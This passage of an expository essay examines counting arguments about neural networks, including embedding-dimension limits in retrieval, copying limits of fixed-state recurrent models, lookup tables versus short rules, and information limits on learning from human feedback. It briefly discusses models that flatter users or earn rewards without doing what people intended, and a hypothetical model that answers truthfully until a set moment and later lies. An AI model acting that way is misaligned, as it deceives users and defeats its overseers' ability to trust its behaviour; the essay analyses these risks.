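Later work mostly supports this reading. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that on realistic benchmarks, too, retrievers fall far short of what their document vectors allow. It also proves that learning to embed queries can be hard for a broad class of training methods. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed by the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. The volume bound grows just as slowly when $k$ is fixed. For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion raises the minimum from 12 dimensions to 17. By contrast, *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) reports a manual review of 500 failed product searches that attributed 40.2% of them to too few dimensions.

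It's also doubtful that users need every possible set. Weller and colleagues argue that searches increasingly combine unrelated categories, such as novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand. They calculate that one existing test collection of 325,000 documents has $7.1\times10^{91}$ possible sets of 20. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about $10^{47}$ ten-word queries, so even a perfect search engine answering all of them would return fewer than one in $10^{44}$ of those sets.

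Systems can avoid the single-vector limit by comparing queries and documents in more detail. BM25 scores documents by the query words they contain, which amounts to using a very long vector with an entry for every word. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the small collection with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when they gave it the queries and all 46 documents in one prompt. Reading every document this way would be too slow for a large collection, so search engines usually apply such models only to a short list from a faster system.

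### Text copied from a fixed-size state

Recurrent models process text one token at a time and keep information about it in an activation state of fixed size. The best-known recent example is Mamba, a state-space model. These models run efficiently on long inputs because their memory doesn't grow, but Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that this fixed memory limits what they can copy.

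Suppose a model with a state of $s$ bits reads a string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ and must then repeat it. Once it has read the string, its output depends only on its state and its fixed weights. Each of the $2^s$ states leads to one output, so the model can repeat at most $2^s$ of the $D^L$ strings. If all strings are equally likely, its chance of success is at most $2^s/D^L$. Adding weights or computing for longer on each token doesn't raise this limit.

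A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits, enough for about 2,050 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random string of 2,100 tokens carries about 780 bits more than the state can hold, so the model's chance of copying the string is at most 1 in $2^{780}$.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a record of every token it has read. A mechanism called attention lets it consult all these records each time it produces a token. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies text by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the input, then writing the token that comes next. This can fail only if a sequence of that length occurs twice in the input. For a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of failure when matching on four tokens is below 1 in 6 million. The network can stay small because the text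 is held in the records, which grow with the input.

Recurrent models did worse in experiments than the bound requires. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy random letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the best transformer stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens. When existing language models had to find one person's number in an invented phone book with 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The large Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold the texts they failed to copy, so the count alone can't explain these failures either.

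Two further tests fit the idea that arbitrary content is hard to store in a fixed-size state. In the first, models copied ordinary text with its words shuffled, which makes it harder to compress. Shuffling reduced Mamba's accuracy more than the transformers', and the largest Mamba model copied no shuffled strings of 300 tokens correctly. In the second, models had to find a short sequence in a longer text and output what followed it. Recurrent models did poorly when the sequence was given after the text, but handled longer texts perfectly when it was given first, because they could then ignore everything that didn't match.

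Engineers can enlarge the state, as *StateX* (2025) does for recurrent models after training, but a state of any fixed size still holds only a limited amount of information. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025) extends the bound to table lookup, where the state must grow in proportion to the number of entries. Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention, and several companies have since built them. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

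Hybrids avoid the bound only if part of their memory grows with the input. According to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), even one attention layer that covers the whole input can carry the information needed for recall, and the hybrid's memory then grows in proportion to its share of such layers. If the attention layers see only a fixed window of recent tokens, the total memory is fixed and the bound applies to everything older. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested which part handles recall by letting hybrids read a text, then erasing either the attention records or the recurrent state before asking a question. It concluded that the recurrent state doesn't work as a memory for looking up particular items.

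The recurrent layers can still reduce the memory that attention needs. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) considers a task in which numbers in the text specify how far back the model must copy from. A two-layer hybrid can solve it with memory roughly proportional to the longest of these distances, which may be far shorter than the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a task that requires tracking a series of rearrangements and then fetching the item they lead to. It proves that a hybrid can do this and that a recurrent model with limited precision can't. It also proves that a transformer can't, given a standard but unproven assumption about circuits.

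### Extra steps and outside storage

The counting limits on weights, vectors and states each apply to one component, so engineers can often avoid them by changing another part of the system. Extra computation helps if the system can return to the original information. A recurrent model that can reread its input can copy a text of any length by outputting one token per pass and keeping a counter of its position. For a million tokens, the counter needs 20 bits, but the copying takes a million passes.

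Writing out intermediate steps can also reduce the number of weights a task requires. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies questions that chain several facts, such as where someone's employer was born. It proves a minimum number of weights for models that must answer without writing down the intermediate facts. But extra steps can't recover an arbitrary fact that is missing from both the weights and the input.

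Engineers usually supply missing facts from storage outside the model, such as a database. The counting limit still applies, because the model and database together must hold every bit, but engineers can enlarge the database without retraining the model. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested a language model on questions about facts it could not have known from training. The model answered none correctly without a memory, 36.3% with a store of limited size and 73.7% with all the facts in its input. About five in six of the failures with the limited store happened because the necessary fact never reached the model.

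External storage also helps only if the model uses it. In *The Library Theorem* (2026), models looked up random codes and numbers in an external store as instructed. When the stored content was familiar, they often generated plausible answers from their weights instead, and in most runs of the largest test with familiar content, they never opened a page of the store.

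## Why a behaviour with a vast table can have a short rule

A language model has to store a stranger's birth date, because no rule determines it, but it doesn't have to store the sum of 4,817 and 2,096, because a procedure that fits on a page gives every sum. Many counting arguments don't account for this difference. They rest on the premise that a behaviour can't be built if nobody could store its table, the list of all possible inputs with the right output for each. That premise is true for nearly all functions, but it is false for many of the functions that people want.

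### Description length

The *description length* of a function is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language, such as a programming language. A yes/no function of $n$ binary inputs has a table of $T = 2^n$ bits. Its description length is never much more than $T$, because a description can quote the table, but it may be far less. "Yes if the number of ones is odd" defines a function of 1,000 inputs in one line, although its table has $2^{1000}$ rows. The choice of language makes little difference when tables are long, because we can convert a description from one language to another by adding an interpreter, a program in the second language that runs the first, and the interpreter has the same length for every function.

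Few functions have a description much shorter than their table. There are $2^L-1$ strings of fewer than $L$ bits, and each describes at most one function. So of the $2^T$ functions with a $T$-bit table, fewer than $2^{T-c+1}$ have a description at least $c$ bits shorter than the table, which is a share below $2^{1-c}$. For any number of inputs, fewer than one function in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than its table. With ten inputs, the table has 1,024 bits, and fewer than $2^{101}$ of the $2^{1024}$ functions have a description of 100 bits or less.

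A network's weights, together with a program that runs the network, describe the function it computes. So a network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits can compute a function only if the function's description length is at most $Wb$ plus the length of that program. This condition doesn't involve the length of the table. Meeting it isn't always enough, because a short program may take far too long to run.

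### Adding twenty numbers

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, gives an example in which both the table and the rule are easy to picture. A person who cannot add sits in a room, receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and must return their sum by following a book. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on, nested twenty levels deep. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and continues until the twentieth number leads to the sum. The book needs $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ entries. Even if the universe contains $10^{100}$ atoms, as Levesque supposes, each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ entries. A book with only $10^{20}$ entries would cover one list in $10^{180}$.

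Book B, which Levesque describes as "more like a pamphlet", contains a table of the sums of all pairs of digits and a few short procedures. One of them adds a single digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 085, the reader looks up 7 + 5, gets 12, writes the 2 and carries the 1. The reader then looks up 1 + 8 for the next digit and 0 + 0 for the last, which gives 092. Another procedure repeats this twenty times to add up a column of digits, and a final one works through the ten columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. This takes $3\times20\times10 = 600$ lookups in a table of 100 entries.

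He also considers books between these extremes, which trade the size of the table against the number of steps:

| What the table contains | Entries | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of all lists of twenty numbers (Book A) | $10^{200}$ | 1 |
| Sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers | $10^{20}$ | 20, plus some for the carries |
| Sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers | 10,000 | 300 |
| Sums of all pairs of digits (Book B) | 100 | 600 |

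Adding a twenty-first number to the list would make Book A ten billion times longer. Levesque estimates that a version of Book B for lists of any length would need perhaps one extra page.

The short rule also gives a small circuit. The twenty numbers take up 680 bits in binary. Summing them takes nineteen additions of at most 38 binary digits each, which at five gates per digit is at most 3,610 gates. By Shannon's bound, nearly every yes/no function of 680 bits needs more than $10^{201}$ gates.

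### Tables of conversations

Conversation is a harder case, because nobody can write its rule on a page. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a team of programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's lines are sensible. A simple machine then finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Block argued that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", so intelligence cannot mean sensible behaviour.

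Block himself raised the objection that the list would be impossibly long. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour has room for 100 of them, there are $10^{1500}$ strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that if the machine has one fixed reply to each remark, the table needs to list only the judge's side. On Block's figures, that reduces the count to $10^{750}$, which is still impossibly long. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is fair in a dispute about definitions, but an engineer needs a machine that can be built.

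Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated the longest conversation that a physical table could cover. He assumed that the universe stores one bit in every smallest volume that physics recognises, which gives about $10^{184}$ bits, and rounded this up to $10^{200}$, or roughly $2^{670}$. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations the table must include. The table could therefore cover only about 670 characters, which is less than a minute of speech. If the universe could store $10^{1200}$ bits, the limit would still be only about 4,000 characters. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also allowed for the time that signals take to arrive from distant storage, which cut the limit to 27 seconds. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic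 centimetre and all the storage within a mile, the limit fell to 5.6 seconds.

A designer could still store a fraction of the conversations and hope that the judge picks one of them. Shieber shows that random testing would expose this. If a machine responds sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones is at most about 1 in 500. For 1,000 conversations, the chance is at most about 1 in $10^{27}$.

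The same arithmetic applies to language models. A trillion 16-bit weights hold fewer than $2^{44}$ bits, so a conversation table of that size could cover only about 44 characters. Language models reply sensibly to far longer messages, so they cannot be looking up a stored reply to each one. Gyges finds a count of $10^{270}$ situations in van Rooij and coauthors' argument, which likewise rules out a learner that memorises every situation in a fifteen-minute conversation. But people hold such conversations every day without any such table in their brains.

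An enormous table can have a short description. Book A can be described by Book B plus an instruction to run Book B on every possible list and write down the results. McDermott makes the same point about conversation, arguing that if someone wrote an ordinary program that conversed like a person, an automatic procedure could turn it into Block's table without anyone composing the replies.

None of this proves that a particular behaviour has a short rule. Levesque uses the summation room to argue that nobody could fake Chinese conversation with simple tricks, but he concedes that we can only guess what a book for Chinese would contain, or whether one could exist. Since some people can hold a conversation, a rule for conversation need be no longer than a complete description of one such person, though that description could be very long.

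### Why feasible networks work on real data

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, ask how networks succeed when possible functions far outnumber feasible networks. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and a function that gives the probability that a photograph shows a cat must assign a number to each. Yet networks with millions of weights classify photographs well. They answer that the physical world produces data with a special structure, and that networks of modest size can represent functions with the same structure.

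Lin and colleagues start with the probability of an image given that it shows a cat, and its probability given that it shows a dog. Bayes' theorem converts these into the probability that a given image shows a cat, and a standard final layer of a network can do the conversion. The rest of the network has to compute $-\ln p$ for each animal, where $p$ is the probability of the image given that animal. They write $-\ln p$ as a polynomial in the pixel values, which is a constant plus multiples of single pixel values, of products of two pixel values, and so on.

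Networks can evaluate polynomials cheaply. Any smooth activation function that isn't a straight line is curved somewhere, so a pair of units can approximate the square of a small number. Two such pairs can multiply, because

$$(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2 = 4uv.$$

Four hidden units are therefore enough to multiply two numbers as accurately as desired, provided the weights can be large and precise enough. The size of the network then depends on how many multiplications the polynomial requires. For an arbitrary function of $n$ bits, this offers no saving over the table, because the polynomial has $2^n$ coefficients, as many as the table has rows.

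Three properties common in physics make the polynomial much smaller. Lin and colleagues illustrate them with the air pressures a microphone records at $n$ successive moments. The first property is **low order**. The equations of physics mostly involve products of at most two to four quantities, and the bell-shaped distributions that arise when many small influences add up need only products of two. A polynomial with products of at most two pressures has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients, which is 501,501 for 1,000 readings. The second is **locality**, which means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 3,000 coefficients remain. The third is **symmetry**, which here means that the same law holds at every moment. All coefficients of the same kind are then equal, which leaves one number for the constant, one for single readings,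 one for their squares and one for products of neighbours. (Lin and colleagues count 2,000 coefficients after locality and three after symmetry, because they leave out the squares.) These four numbers determine every row of the table, which has about $10^{2408}$ rows if each reading can take 256 values.

Those four numbers describe only a simple kind of noise. Speech has patterns that stretch over many readings, and a photograph of a cat is more complicated still. For such data, Lin and colleagues rely on **hierarchy**, the fact that complicated things often form through a series of simple steps. In their simplified example, the choice between cat and dog determines a colouring, body shape and posture. These determine a flat image, which is then shifted and resized before a background is added. Each step needs a modest number of parameters, even though the number of possible images is enormous.

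A classifier has to run this process backwards, from the image to the animal. Lin and colleagues prove that the best possible inference can undo the steps one at a time, so a deep network can use some of its layers for each step. Depth can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 31 multiplications and 124 units. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs $2^{32}$ units, about 4.3 billion.

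The proof that a network can work backwards step by step doesn't limit how hard each step is to undo. Encryption is also a series of simple steps, and its designers choose them so that nobody without the key can feasibly reverse them. A short description of how the world produces data can also take a huge amount of computation to follow. Lin and colleagues say that 32 parameters of particle physics specify the process that turns primordial hydrogen into images of galaxies, but simulating that process particle by particle is far beyond any computer. They claim only that efficient networks for the individual steps are plausible, and they warn that a simple process can look complicated when we observe only some of its variables. The success of image classifiers supports their account more strongly than the physics does on its own.

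### From a suitable function to a successful learner

Lin and colleagues address whether a network can represent the right function and how large it must be, but not how training finds that function. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) examine part of that question, which is why networks trained on one set of images do well on new ones. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and they can fit the examples exactly in many different ways. Restricting the functions a network can represent does not explain why training arrives at a function that works on new images.

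A common answer is that training favours smooth or simple functions among those that fit the data. Batterman and Woodward find this plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why that preference leads to correct answers. They argue that the rest of the explanation is the structure of the images. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges, and this pattern repeats at coarse and fine scales. Ruderman and Bialek found such a pattern in photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Most pictures are also clearly of either a cat or a dog, so few cases are near the boundary. Batterman and Woodward report that current networks may fail to learn when data lack this kind of structure.

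A referee suggested that any helpful feature of the data could be redescribed as a restriction on the functions the network effectively uses. But that would still not explain why real-world images suit those functions. A learner biased towards smooth functions does well on photographs and badly on encrypted files, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

This objection is serious for anyone who thinks a short rule guarantees successful training. It doesn't refute the narrower reply to the counting argument, that a vast table doesn't make a behaviour impossible to build. It is also consistent with the claim by Lin and colleagues that the functions networks can represent with few parameters are a tiny minority, as are the data the world produces, and that the two happen to resemble each other.

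### Behaviours with no short rule

The reply from structure would fail for a wanted behaviour whose shortest description is longer than the network can hold. Arbitrary facts are the clearest example. When a behaviour combines a short rule with arbitrary exceptions, the number of exceptions matters. Suppose a designer wants a model to follow a simple rule for all $10^{15}$ three-token prompts except a million that fit no pattern. Naming one prompt takes about 50 bits, so the exceptions add at most 50 million bits to the description. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, about 14 million weights could store them. With 100 trillion patternless exceptions, a tenth of all the prompts, the list would take about $4.7\times10^{14}$ bits even in its most compact form, roughly 29 times what a trillion 16-bit weights can hold.

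To use a counting argument against a particular behaviour, a critic would need evidence that the behaviour has no short description. Failing to find one is weak evidence, because a function can look random and still have one. The digits of $\pi$ look random, yet a short program prints as many of them as anyone wants. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that it is impossible in general to prove that no short description exists. If some fixed set of true axioms could prove that a particular function's description length exceeds a trillion bits, a program could search through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the function it concerns. That program would describe the function in far fewer than a trillion bits, which contradicts the proof.

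Critics can still argue from how a behaviour came about. We can be almost certain that a list of a billion encryption keys has no short description, because a random generator produced them. Human preferences have a less clear-cut history. Evolution, culture and individual experience have shaped them in accidental ways that no general principle would predict, and a critic could argue that these accidents make any accurate description long. To succeed, the critic would have to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the accidents and show that the total exceeds what a network can store. Counting the situations in which people might consult their preferences doesn't give that estimate.

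## Whether a short specification can settle a large number of weights

Even when the desired behaviour has a short description, a designer still has to get it into the network, and the designer's contribution looks small compared with the trained weights. Suppose the training program, the choice of architecture and the written instructions total ten million bits. A trillion 16-bit weights hold $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits. A critic can argue that the specification is far too short to determine the weights, so nobody designed what the trained network does.

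The count behind this argument is correct, because nearly all weight settings have no specification that short. But a short specification, such as "Set every weight to zero", can still decide all trillion weights. The critic therefore needs the further premise that no setting with a short specification has the wanted behaviour.

### Genomes and brains

The human brain is a large network that grew from a much shorter specification. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimates that the brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections. Identifying the neuron a connection leads to takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx 37$ bits, so a list covering every connection takes about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits. The genome has about three billion base pairs of four kinds, which hold at most $6\times10^9$ bits. The list would need roughly 600,000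 times as much space as the genome provides, even without the strength of each connection.

A genome can list the connections of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that recording whether each pair of neurons is connected takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits.

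A mammal's genome has to encode rules for growing connections instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and nerve fibres can find their targets by the molecules on other cells' surfaces. Such rules can determine specific behaviour. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and Zador reports that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still build burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome also encodes ways of learning. A young rat's brain maps its surroundings the first time the rat explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the contents of each map depend on the place.

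In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen estimates how much genetic information separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. The two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nielsen notes that nobody knows what share of these bits concerns the brain, and assumes half for the sake of argument. That leaves about as much information as 25 million words of English. A description of every connection in the brain, with ten numbers for each, would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than 500 million times as much. His estimate covers only the changes to an already capable brain, not the information needed to specify a human brain from nothing.

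Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave a binary label to every unit in a network that recognised handwritten digits and had about 600,000 weights. A smaller network, with about 2,000 weights, took the labels of two units and output the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, put the reproduced weights into the large network, and repeated the cycle. Using only weights generated by the small network, the large one recognised 94% of new digits without further training, compared with 98% after ordinary training and 10% by chance. Shuffling those weights reduced accuracy to chance. On colour photographs in ten categories, a similar method with 92-fold compression reached 76%, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

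The repeated cycle steers the large network towards weights that a short rule can generate. Weights from ordinary training may have no such rule, but the experimenters could use any weights that worked. But the compressed rule didn't help with every other task. A network that started with the weights for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights.

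The brain is strong evidence that a short specification can produce a large working network, but much weaker evidence that a designer can write a specification for a behaviour chosen in advance. Evolution had no such target, and Zador notes that it operated on "countless quadrillions of individuals".

### Choosing a behaviour rather than a weight setting

A designer who wants a behaviour can accept any weight setting that produces it, whereas the critic's count treats the task as choosing one setting. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, reordering the units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, and there are $1000!\approx 2^{8529}$ possible orders. If the units all differ, about 8,529 bits of the weight setting don't affect what the network does.

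Suppose a share $v$ of all settings of a network's weights has the wanted behaviour, and a short program generates settings in a fixed, random-looking sequence. A suitable setting should turn up after about $1/v$ attempts, so its position in the sequence takes about $\log_2(1/v)$ bits to write down. The position and the program together fix every weight. If one setting in $2^{100}$ has the behaviour, about 100 bits plus the program are enough, whether the network has a million weights or a trillion. Finding the position by trial would take about $2^{100}$ attempts, so the argument shows only that a short specification exists.

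### Weights compiled from a written program

A designer who can write the behaviour as a program can sometimes avoid the search. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that translates a program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The designer writes in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that change the value at each position separately into ordinary layers of units. It turns operations that gather values from selected positions into attention.

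One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are x. It marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then uses attention to average the marks up to each position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Another program, which is four lines long, sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many others in the list are smaller, then moves the number to the position given by that count. For 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 10 goes first, 20 next and 30 last.

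To produce the weights, the compiler works out which values each variable can take, selects a ready-made block of weights for each operation and arranges the blocks in layers. A larger vocabulary or a longer maximum input requires more weights, but the program stays the same length.

Lindner and colleagues then used training to compress the sorting network's internal vectors into fewer dimensions. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers produced different values. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed one apparently represented the position as a single quantity. So even when a designer had specified the behaviour with a four-line program, networks with that behaviour could work differently inside.

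Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. The main obstacle is presumably that nobody can write the program, since a compiler can fill in any number of weights once it has a program.

### Training with very few numbers

For behaviours that nobody can write as a program, engineers usually start with a pre-trained model and adjust its weights, which they call fine-tuning. The adjustment may need far fewer free numbers than the model has weights. One way to find out how few is to keep the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ fixed, and train only a short vector $z$:

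$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

The smallest length of $z$ that gives close to full performance is the task's *intrinsic dimension*.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, similarly reduces how many numbers are trained for each weight matrix $W$. It replaces $W$ with $W+AB$, where $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, and trains only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=1$, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Tina* (2025) describes using LoRA to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights.

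Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further. Their method changes each weight matrix to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the two strongest patterns in $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices that mix these patterns. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which all the matrices in the model can share. Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, so training can turn a given starting model into at most $2^{208}$ different models.

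They applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, using 7,500 mathematical word problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, a program rewarded those with the right answer, and training made the rewarded solutions more probable. After three passes through the problems, accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, and to 95% with 120.

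The size of that gain depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems and compared the results with baseline scores from another paper, in which the untrained model already solved 88.2% of the word problems. The gain on word problems was then under four percentage points, but the gain across six mathematics tests was larger:

| Numbers trained | Word problems (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
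|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

On the six-test average, 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from training every weight.

When the model learned to imitate written solutions to the word problems instead of learning from rewards, accuracy reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces the model to store many details that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so four solutions to each of 7,500 problems over three passes give at most 90,000 bits, of which the 13 numbers can retain only 208.

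Those 208 bits can't contain everything a model needs to solve word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the pre-trained weights and that training mainly changed the model's style, for example by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. The experiments covered only mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

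### A limit on what feedback can select

One form of the designer's counting argument is still valid, but it counts possible behaviours and bits of feedback instead of weights. Suppose the designer wants one of $M$ possible behaviours, each equally likely before any feedback. Identifying the wanted behaviour takes $\log_2 M$ bits. If the feedback carries $C$ bits about it on average, at least $\log_2 M-C$ bits of uncertainty remain.

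Now suppose the learner settles on one behaviour and is wrong with probability $p$. Stating whether the choice is right takes at most one bit. If it's wrong, naming the right behaviour takes at most $\log_2 M$ more. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $1+p\log_2 M$, which gives

$$p \ge 1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

This is a form of Fano's inequality. With $M=2^{1000}$ and $C=100$, the probability that the learner ends up with the wrong behaviour is at least $1-101/1000=0.899$, however many weights it has and however good its training method is.

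If the feedback is always exactly 100 bits long, the learner does far worse than this, because $2^{100}$ messages can lead to at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{1000}$ behaviours. Fano's inequality is looser because $C$ is an average. Feedback that identifies the behaviour one time in ten, and is otherwise useless, also carries 100 bits on average and succeeds about 10% of the time. To get the error down to 10%, the feedback must carry at least 899 bits. That isn't necessarily a lot, since 1,000 accurate answers to well-chosen yes/no questions could identify the behaviour exactly.

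Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to people who give feedback on a model's output. In Cao's account, what a person wants first becomes a private judgement and then a visible response, such as a rating. Neither step can add information about what the person wants, so the step that carries less information limits $C$. Suppose the right action costs at most $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and any action that doesn't match the target costs at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. The average cost is then at least

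$$(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

whenever this is positive. Cao concludes that more data alone cannot get below this floor and that more complex values require more informative feedback. Once training has extracted the useful information, further training tends to fit quirks in how people respond. Cao suggests that this may help explain why some models flatter users or earn rewards without doing what people intended. But Cao leaves the measurement of real feedback capacities to future work, so the formula doesn't yet give an error rate for any actual system.

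The claim about data also depends on how Cao sets up the problem. Each response concerns a newly drawn target, and the learner must act after seeing only one response about it. Responses about other targets can't reveal this one. When people give repeated feedback about the same target, the information can accumulate, so ten responses of 100 bits each could in principle supply all 1,000 bits.

A high error rate may also matter little if many wrong behaviours are nearly as good as the right one. One of Cao's examples is ranking, where the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have $10!$ possible orders, so $\log_2 M$ is about 21.8. With 10 bits of feedback, the learner misses the exact order at least about half the time. But two orders may disagree on only one of the 45 pairs, so the formula guarantees only that the average loss is at least about 1.1%. Using only orders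 that differ more from one another would raise the minimum loss from each mistake, but it would also reduce $M$.

### What pre-training changes

The premise that all behaviours are equally likely doesn't fit a language model that has been pre-trained on text. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the wanted behaviour is one of $2^{80}$ that pre-training has made plausible. An 80-bit message can identify which one, so 100 bits of feedback could be enough even though $2^{1000}$ behaviours remain possible. The instruction "Answer in French" is only 128 bits long at 8 bits per character, yet it can change a model's reply to every prompt, because training has already taught the model French and given it a tendency to follow instructions.

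In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information such adaptation takes. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. They looked for short programs for mathematics, translation and following instructions. The programs could use a language model's weights, which didn't count towards their length. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong results on some of these tasks. The program sizes are upper limits on the tasks' complexity, because shorter programs may exist.

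Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a model with only pre-training typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. After post-training, much shorter programs could reach the same scores. Post-training therefore accounted for a substantial part of the reduction in program length, even if the model's knowledge came mostly from pre-training.

The information that pre-training saves the designer from specifying comes from text, most of which other people wrote for other purposes. The critic is therefore right that the designer doesn't choose most of what the weights contain. The designer can still get the wanted behaviour, but only if pre-training makes it reasonably likely. If pre-training gives it probability $q$, an efficient message needs about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to single it out. That is 80 bits when $q=2^{-80}$, but 1,200 bits when $q=2^{-1200}$, more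 than the 1,000 bits needed when all $2^{1000}$ behaviours are equally likely. The results on mathematics and translation are good evidence that pre-training makes competence at those tasks more likely, but weaker evidence about behaviours that people rarely write about or describe in conflicting ways.

The feedback must also distinguish between the behaviours that remain plausible. A designer cannot tell from a million ratings of answers given before Arvan's set moment whether the model has learned his truthful function or the one that later lies. If the designer has only those ratings, the outcome depends on which of the two functions pre-training and the training method already favour.

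## Whether learning is impossible when all targets are allowed

Arvan's two functions fit the same ratings. Every learning problem has a similar ambiguity, because a finite set of examples leaves some inputs unseen. The *no-free-lunch theorems* are counting arguments about this ambiguity. They show that every learner does equally badly when we average over all the ways of assigning outputs to the unseen inputs.

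### Eight ways to finish a table

Suppose a target has three binary inputs, so its table has eight rows. A learner has seen five of them: inputs 000, 001, 010 and 100 give 0, and 011 gives 1. The rows for 101, 110 and 111 are missing, and there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to fill them in.

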